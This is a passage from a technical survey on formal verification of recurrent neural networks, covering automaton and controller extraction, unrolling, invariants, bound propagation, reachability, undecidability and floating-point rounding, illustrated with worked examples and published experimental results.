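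Extraction is also limited for a network that scores balanced parentheses by their depth, because no weighted automaton can represent that function exactly. The extracted automata handled nesting of depth one with M = 5 and depth two with M = 15. However, the automata from the random-automaton experiments ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, so they could serve as substitutes.

### Replacing the network with a controller

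Using the extracted model in place of the network changes what verification has to show, which matters most for networks that choose actions. Engineers often model the environment of such a network as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a finite number of states and known probabilities for where each action leads. The controller receives only an observation, which can be the same in several states, so it may need to remember the past.

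According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems (2023)*, checking an RNN controller against a temporal property in such an environment is hard in general. Efficient methods exist for finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node n and observation z determine the probability c(a | n, z) of each action a and the probability u(n′ | n, z) of each next node n′.

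Combining the controller with the environment gives a Markov chain whose states are pairs, much like the product of two DFAs. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of moving from environment state s and node n to s′ and n′ as

u(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ c(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

where z is the observation in s and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. A model checker then solves a system of linear equations to find the probability of reaching a goal, or the expected cost of getting there.

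The Markov assumption holds by construction, because a pair contains everything the next step depends on. The environment model supplies the probabilities, so there is no sampling error. The result is exact for that controller in that environment.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) extracts the controller by inserting a small network that turns the hidden state into B values, each −1, 0 or 1. The controller then has at most 3ᴮ memory nodes, and simulations show which of them occur and how they follow one another.

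If the controller fails the check, they look at its action probabilities in the critical pairs of state and node. Nearly equal probabilities suggest that the network hasn't learned which action to choose, so they train it on more examples that start from those states. If the controller strongly favors a wrong action, they give it more memory. In their small example, three states look identical and the goal requires a success probability of at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always moves up succeeds with probability 1/3, but a two-node controller can meet the requirement by alternating between up and down.

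In Carr and colleagues' largest test, an agent had to avoid obstacles in an environment with 160,000 states. A controller with nine nodes succeeded with probability 0.98, and the whole procedure took a little over two hours. They say their controllers are within 2% of the optimum, but their results don't always support this. The expected cost was 13.29 in a maze with 23 states, about 10% higher than the 12.04 from a conventional solver. On a 5 × 5 grid it was 5.91, about 9% higher than the solver's 5.42.

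Hudák and colleagues use a similar approach for larger environments. They train the network by reinforcement learning on simulations, then train a second network with a small, discrete memory to imitate its actions, and extract the controller from the second network. The table shows average probabilities of success for three of their environments, and those of SAYNT, a solver that works directly on the environment model.

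| Environment | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Extracted controller, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The controllers needed only three memory nodes. On a smaller problem where a robot collects rocks, SAYNT did better than both the network and the controller.

In the last two columns, only the networks' success figures have a margin of error. Hudák and colleagues estimated each one from 512 simulations, which by Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.06 with 95% confidence. The simulations therefore could not establish that a single drone network was better than its controller.

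But the exact figure may not hold for the network, because a controller can pass when the network it came from would fail, or vice versa. The guarantee covers the deployed system only if engineers deploy the controller instead of the network.

Losing N's fault during extraction is an advantage for someone who intends to run P instead of N, although such a loss is usually a worry.

The replacement can also perform worse. In one family of obstacle-avoidance problems, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues retrained the imitating network without its discrete memory, it matched the original, so the loss came from the limited memory and not from poor imitation.

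A verified controller can still fail in use if the environment model is wrong. Hudák and colleagues partly address this by checking the controller against a family of models that differ in their probabilities or rewards. After each round of training, they compute exactly which model is worst for the current controller and add it to the models used for training. For a drone problem with 3,200 models, the controllers' worst-case success probability averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. Training on randomly chosen models instead made learning unstable and produced much worse controllers. The guarantee covers all 3,200 models, but a real drone may encounter conditions that none of them describes.

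## What formal proof adds and where it stops

A formal proof applies to the network itself, so it needs neither a sampling distribution nor an extracted automaton. It covers every string in a stated set, including those a sampler would almost never produce. A sound verifier therefore cannot certify N, the network that wrongly accepts strings beginning with twenty 1s followed by 000, as correct on a set that includes such strings. But the verifier can return "unknown" or run out of time, and this happens often with recurrent networks.

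### Unrolling

The simplest approach is to unroll the RNN into a feed-forward network and apply an existing verifier for such networks. Unrolling copies the RNN once per time step and feeds the hidden state of each copy into the next. For n steps, the unrolled network produces the same output as the RNN on every sequence of length n.

Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unroll networks whose neurons compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Such a neuron either passes z on unchanged or outputs zero, and a variable d, which must be 0 or 1, can record which. If M is larger than the size of any value z can take, four constraints describe y = ReLU(z) exactly:

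y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·d, y ≤ z + M·(1 − d).

The verifier adds constraints for the permitted inputs and for the negation of the property, then runs a mixed-integer linear programming solver to look for values that meet all the constraints. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. The method is sound and complete for the chosen length, so with enough time it always gives the right answer.

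If N consists of ReLU neurons, a solver could prove that it makes no error on strings of 22 symbols. At 23 symbols, the solver would return twenty 1s followed by 000 as a counterexample. Exhaustive testing finds the same fault, but a solver can sometimes rule out many strings at once. It might therefore still reach the necessary length with a trigger of sixty 1s, where exhaustive testing is infeasible, but this is not guaranteed. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz explain in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) that the time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons in the worst case.

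Akintunde and colleagues tested their tool, RNSVerify, on a network with 16 hidden units that pushes a pendulum left or right to balance it. The pendulum starts upright or leaning slightly to the right, and the property they checked limits how far left it may lean after n steps. With a limit of π/70 radians, the tool found a violation at three steps. The pendulum started upright and motionless, and the network kept pushing it in the same direction until it leaned 0.046 radians to the left.

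With a looser limit of π/10, the time rose from 0.004 seconds for one step to 32 seconds for seven. It then fell to 0.7 seconds for eight steps, probably because the property fails there and the solver can stop at the first counterexample. The number of constraints grew faster than the number of steps, from 336 for one step to 6,181 for eight, because the tool adds a new unrolled network for every action, repeating all the earlier steps.

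Akintunde and colleagues considered this promising, but a later comparison shows how quickly the running time grows with the number of steps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, ran RNSVerify on a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units that lands a simulated spacecraft. RNSVerify needed more than two hours for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second limit at six. Their method avoids the repeated copies and uses quick estimates to fix some of the 0-or-1 variables in advance. It took about 50 seconds for five steps and between 396 and 553 seconds for ten.

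### Invariants

A proof can avoid the limit on length by using an invariant, which is a set of hidden states that contains the initial state and that no permitted input can lead out of. If no state in the set gives a bad output, the property holds however long the sequence is.

For example, suppose a network's hidden state is a single number h that starts at 0. Its update is h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), and every input x lies between 0 and 1. The interval [0, 2] is an invariant, because if h is at most 2, then 0.5h + x is at most 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. Checking this single step proves that h never exceeds 2 after any number of steps. The interval [0, 1.9] is not an invariant, since an input of 1 takes h from 1.9 to 1.95.

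Sampling would provide little evidence about this limit. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, h settles into a distribution with mean 1, variance (1/12)/(1 − 0.25) = 1/9 and standard deviation 0.33. At any late step, h exceeds 1.75 with a probability of 1 in 288 and 1.9375 with a probability of about 1 in 1.7 million. A tester who recorded the final h of a million random sequences would probably never see it above 1.95. But unrolling six steps shows that six inputs of 1 in a row bring h to 1.97, which refutes the claim that h stays below 1.95. The test would support that false claim just as well as the true claim that h never exceeds 2, which the invariant proves.

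Invariants could also help prove that an extracted automaton matches the network. A tester would draw a box around each group of hidden vectors, with the initial vector in the starting state's box. A verifier would then have to show that each symbol takes every vector in a box into the box of the automaton's next state, and that the network gives the automaton's answer throughout each box. If both hold, the automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network. This would answer Kolen's objection for that network, because small differences between hidden states could never grow enough to change an answer. No choice of boxes can pass this check for N and P, the DFA for strings without 000, because N and P disagree on the trigger.

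### Inferring an invariant automatically

Jacoby and colleagues search for invariants in which each remembered value after n steps lies between a·n and b·n. They treat the remembered values as extra inputs to a single copy of the network and restrict them to these ranges. A verifier for feed-forward networks checks whether one more step keeps the values within their ranges, and whether the ranges are narrow enough to prove the property. If the first check fails, the search widens the ranges. If only the second fails, it narrows them.

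The tool doesn't need to copy the network, so verifying long sequences takes little more computation than verifying short ones. On a small network, it verified a property over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, whereas RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

However, the limits keep growing. In the example with h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), the first input can bring h to 1, so the tightest upper limit of this form is h ≤ n. After 180 steps it allows h to be 180, although h never exceeds 2. In experiments by Jacoby and colleagues, the tool could prove fewer properties at greater lengths because its limits kept loosening while the neurons' values typically did not grow much. Their proofs also cover only lengths up to a maximum chosen in advance.

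The tests used six speaker-recognition networks, each with about 220 neurons but only two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. The tool was given 2,850 robustness questions about sequences of 2 to 20 steps. It proved robustness in 67% of them and was inconclusive on the rest. The median time over all the questions was 5.4 seconds.

These proofs are narrower than the word "robust" suggests. Each query checked only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, although the networks chose among 20 speakers. Each original input was also a single vector repeated at every step, which is much simpler than real speech.

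### Propagating bounds

Many verifiers calculate a range for every neuron, one step at a time, without fixing its exact value. This is fast and sound, but the ranges can become much too wide. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z′ = ReLU(z + y₁ − y₂).

Because y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, y₁ is never larger than y₂, and z stays at its starting value of 0. Separate ranges for y₁ and y₂ omit this relationship. They put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2, which allows y₁ − y₂ to reach 1. The recurrence adds this error at every step, so the calculated upper limit on z rises by 1 each time.

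Linear bounds preserve some of these connections by enclosing each nonlinear function between two straight lines, so the verifier can express the function's limits in terms of the original inputs. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Lin and Hong enclose ReLU(z) between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). The vertical gap between them is −lu/(u − l), which is 0.5 when z lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the range at zero removes this gap because ReLU is linear on each side.

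Each split can double the number of cases, so Lin and Hong split only the neurons that seem to affect the final score most. They start with the earliest of these, since a tighter range at one step also tightens the ranges at later steps.

Liang and colleagues describe how earlier tools for RNNs developed this idea. POPQORN uses linear bounds and was, as far as they know, the first tool to measure how robust an RNN is. Cert-RNN uses zonotopes, which are symmetrical regions that record how several values vary together. Prover combines linear programming with polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides. Cert-RNN and Prover were more precise than earlier work and handled larger problems. All three tools focus on robustness rather than temporal properties.

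### When the ranges grow and when they settle

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies what happens to ranges over very long sequences. In one example, the hidden state is two numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it to about 85% of its length, and adds a small input of size at most ε. The true state therefore never moves more than about 4.7ε from zero. But a rotated box doesn't fit inside an upright box of the same size, so the verifier has to enlarge the box at every step. After t steps, the box extends 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) in each direction, which is more than 22,000ε after 50 steps.

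They also construct an LSTM whose true hidden states stay within a region whose size is proportional to ε, but the calculated box approaches a width of at least 0.94 however small ε is. An LSTM's hidden values lie between −1 and 1, so the box covers almost half the possible range.

Trained networks show a similar effect. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer networks to classify film reviews, changed the vector for one word, and measured the largest change for which a method could still guarantee the answer. With boxes, the typical guarantee for GRUs and LSTMs shrank to about a ten-thousandth of its original size or less within 16 words. When the changed word was 128 or more words from the end, boxes gave no guarantee. Small changes to the hidden states usually died out over time, so the boxes grew because of the method, not the networks.

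Tighter methods worked on longer text but were much slower. Linear bounds still gave useful guarantees at 64 words on every review tested, but each calculation took almost three minutes. With a large enough computing budget, zonotopes kept a tenth of their initial guarantee on most reviews up to 128 words for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM.

Boxes work much better for networks that update each hidden number separately by h′ = a·h + u, with a between 0 and 1, as Mamba and some other state-space models do. This update involves no rotation, so the recurrence adds no error of its own. For a fixed a, the range of h settles to the range of u with both endpoints divided by 1 − a. With a = 0.5 and u between 0 and 1, this gives the invariant [0, 2] from the earlier example.

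In Mamba, a and u depend on the input, but Xie and Alanwar derive a similar calculation and apply it layer by layer. This calculation can cover a review preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if an attacker replaces words with synonyms differently in each copy. For networks with ordinary training, the method certified at most 0.5% of reviews. When the researchers included the guarantee in the training of a simpler recurrent model, the model reached 83.7% accuracy and the method certified 72.2% of reviews.

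These certificates hold for text of unlimited length, but not for arbitrary text. When the preceding text could be any sequence of words from a set of eight, the method certified no reviews. Training also limited how long the models could retain information, and after 4,096 words they held no detectable trace of the review. A network that forgets quickly is easier to certify but may be useless for a task that needs a long memory.

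### Following exact regions

For ReLU networks, a verifier can compute the reachable hidden states exactly. If these states form a polyhedron, the next time step transforms it and splits it wherever a neuron's input changes sign. Each piece is also a polyhedron, but the number of pieces can multiply at every step.

In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues apply this to a network with seven hidden neurons. The network does a version of a task in which people watch moving dots and decide whether they are drifting left or right, and it runs for 110 steps. One property requires the correct decision whenever all the evidence is within a given range on the correct side.

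To avoid following every piece to the end, Zhang and colleagues look for invariants. If one step takes some states in a polyhedron outside it, they move its sides outwards to cover the new states and try again. If they reach a polyhedron that no step leaves and that is still safe, they can ignore everything inside it. The inputs differ between the viewing and response phases, so an invariant for one phase doesn't automatically apply to the other.

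With 100 minutes for each of 30 evidence ranges, the invariant method settled 27 cases. An existing tool that tracks star sets, another exact way of describing regions, settled 19. But the star-set tool took only half a second on the three cases the invariant method could not settle, where the polyhedra soon had about 100,000 sides. Even with seven neurons, success depended heavily on how the verifier described the regions.

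Liang and colleagues also follow polyhedra, simplifying each one by enclosing it in a larger one with fewer corners. If a simplified region contains a bad output, the verifier works backwards to check whether a permitted input can produce it. This gives the yes-or-no answer. To estimate what proportion of the outputs satisfies the property, they draw random points from a box around the output region, discard those that no permitted input can produce, and count how many of the rest satisfy it.

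Tests of the method used five tiny networks with random weights, on sequences of three to six steps. The largest hidden layer had ten neurons. In one case, the network's answer was robust when one input number could rise by 0.05 but not when it could rise by 0.1. For the larger change, 70.5% of the output region still had the original label.

The 70.5% that Liang and colleagues report is a share of output volume. It doesn't mean that 70.5% of the altered inputs keep their label, because a network can map many inputs to a small output region. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, the outputs of y = ReLU(10x − 9) fill the interval [0, 1], so the property "output at most 0.5" holds for 50% of the output volume. But it holds for every x up to 0.95, which is 95% of the inputs.

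The difference can also hide failures. For the same function, the property "output greater than 0" fails for 90% of inputs, since every x up to 0.9 gives exactly 0. These failures all produce the same output point, which has no volume, so the share of the output set that satisfies the property is still 1. The yes-or-no check would report the violation. A tester who wants to know how often a network fails on random inputs should sample the inputs and use the statistical bounds described earlier.

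### Undecidability

Bollig's proof already rules out a verifier that settles every property of every RNN. Another way to see this limit is that an idealised RNN, whose hidden numbers have unlimited precision, can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One hidden number s can store a stack of bits as digits in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. If clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which limits z to between 0 and 1, the network can use the stack as follows:

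- Read the top bit: b = clip(4s − 2).
- Remove the top bit: s′ = 4s − (2b + 1).
- Add a new bit b: s′ = (s + 2b + 1)/4.

For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 below is encoded as 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Reading the top bit gives clip(1.25) = 1, and removing it leaves 1/4, which represents the single bit 0. Two such stacks can store a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of its reading head, and other neurons can store the machine's current state.

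The network can then switch on one particular neuron when the machine halts. A verifier that could always decide whether this neuron stays off would also decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

Hosseini and colleagues show that, for agents acting in an environment, an algorithm can decide every temporal property that covers a fixed number of steps, provided the agents and the environment are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. They prove that the problem is undecidable in general for properties without a time limit.

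### Procedures that sometimes succeed

Hosseini and colleagues therefore use several procedures, each of which can settle some of the unbounded cases. Checking a fixed number of steps can disprove "always φ" by finding a violation, or prove "eventually φ" by showing that φ must occur within those steps. It can't prove "always φ" or disprove "eventually φ".

The verifier can disprove "eventually φ" by finding a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without φ ever holding. The system can then repeat the loop forever. For h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), an input of 0 leaves h at 0, so this one-step loop disproves the claim that h eventually exceeds 1.

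To prove "always φ", the verifier searches for an invariant from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and adds every state they can reach until nothing new appears. The other starts with all states, reachable or not, and calculates where they can be after each step. If they are all in a safe region after some number of steps, and the earlier steps from the initial states are also safe, φ always holds.

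Both searches can miss a simple invariant, such as [0, 2] in the same example. The states reachable from 0 fill [0, 1], then [0, 1.5], then [0, 1.75], and the interval keeps growing toward 2 without reaching it. If the second search starts from [0, 10], it gives [0, 6], [0, 4] and [0, 3]. This is enough to prove that h never exceeds 3, but the upper limit always stays above 2.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the searches on networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, they proved in 5 to 12 seconds that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, the tool proved the limit π/40 in 41 seconds but ran out of time on π/30. The π/30 limit must also hold because it is looser, so a timeout shows only that the search failed, not that the pole can exceed the limit.

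The proofs also use a simplified environment. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the cart's real equations with piecewise-linear approximations.

### Finite precision

Real computers store each hidden number with a fixed number of digits, so every RNN that runs on one is a finite-state machine. Its properties are decidable in principle, because the product search from the first section must eventually run out of new pairs. The Turing machine simulation also fails, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, enough for a stack of only about a dozen bits.

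This helps little in practice. A hidden state of 64 numbers with 32 bits each has up to 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible values, or about 10⁶¹⁶. If the property is a DFA with four states, the product search could have to examine four times as many pairs of hidden state and DFA state. Many of these pairs may be unreachable, but the verifier would have to find out which.

Very low precision makes the search feasible. In the controllers that Carr and colleagues extract, for example, each number in memory has only three possible values, so ten such numbers have at most 59,049 combinations.

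A property proved in exact arithmetic can also fail in the program that runs the network, because the program rounds its numbers. In the example with h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x), h stays below 2 in exact arithmetic. If every input is 1, h is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. But in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, h rounds to exactly 2 at the 25th step.

Verifiers make rounding errors too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that numerical errors in their software can affect their results, but believe these errors are insignificant. Xie and Alanwar recalculated most of their certificates with every limit rounded outwards, so that rounding could not make a range too narrow. Even so, their certificates apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed 32-bit version.
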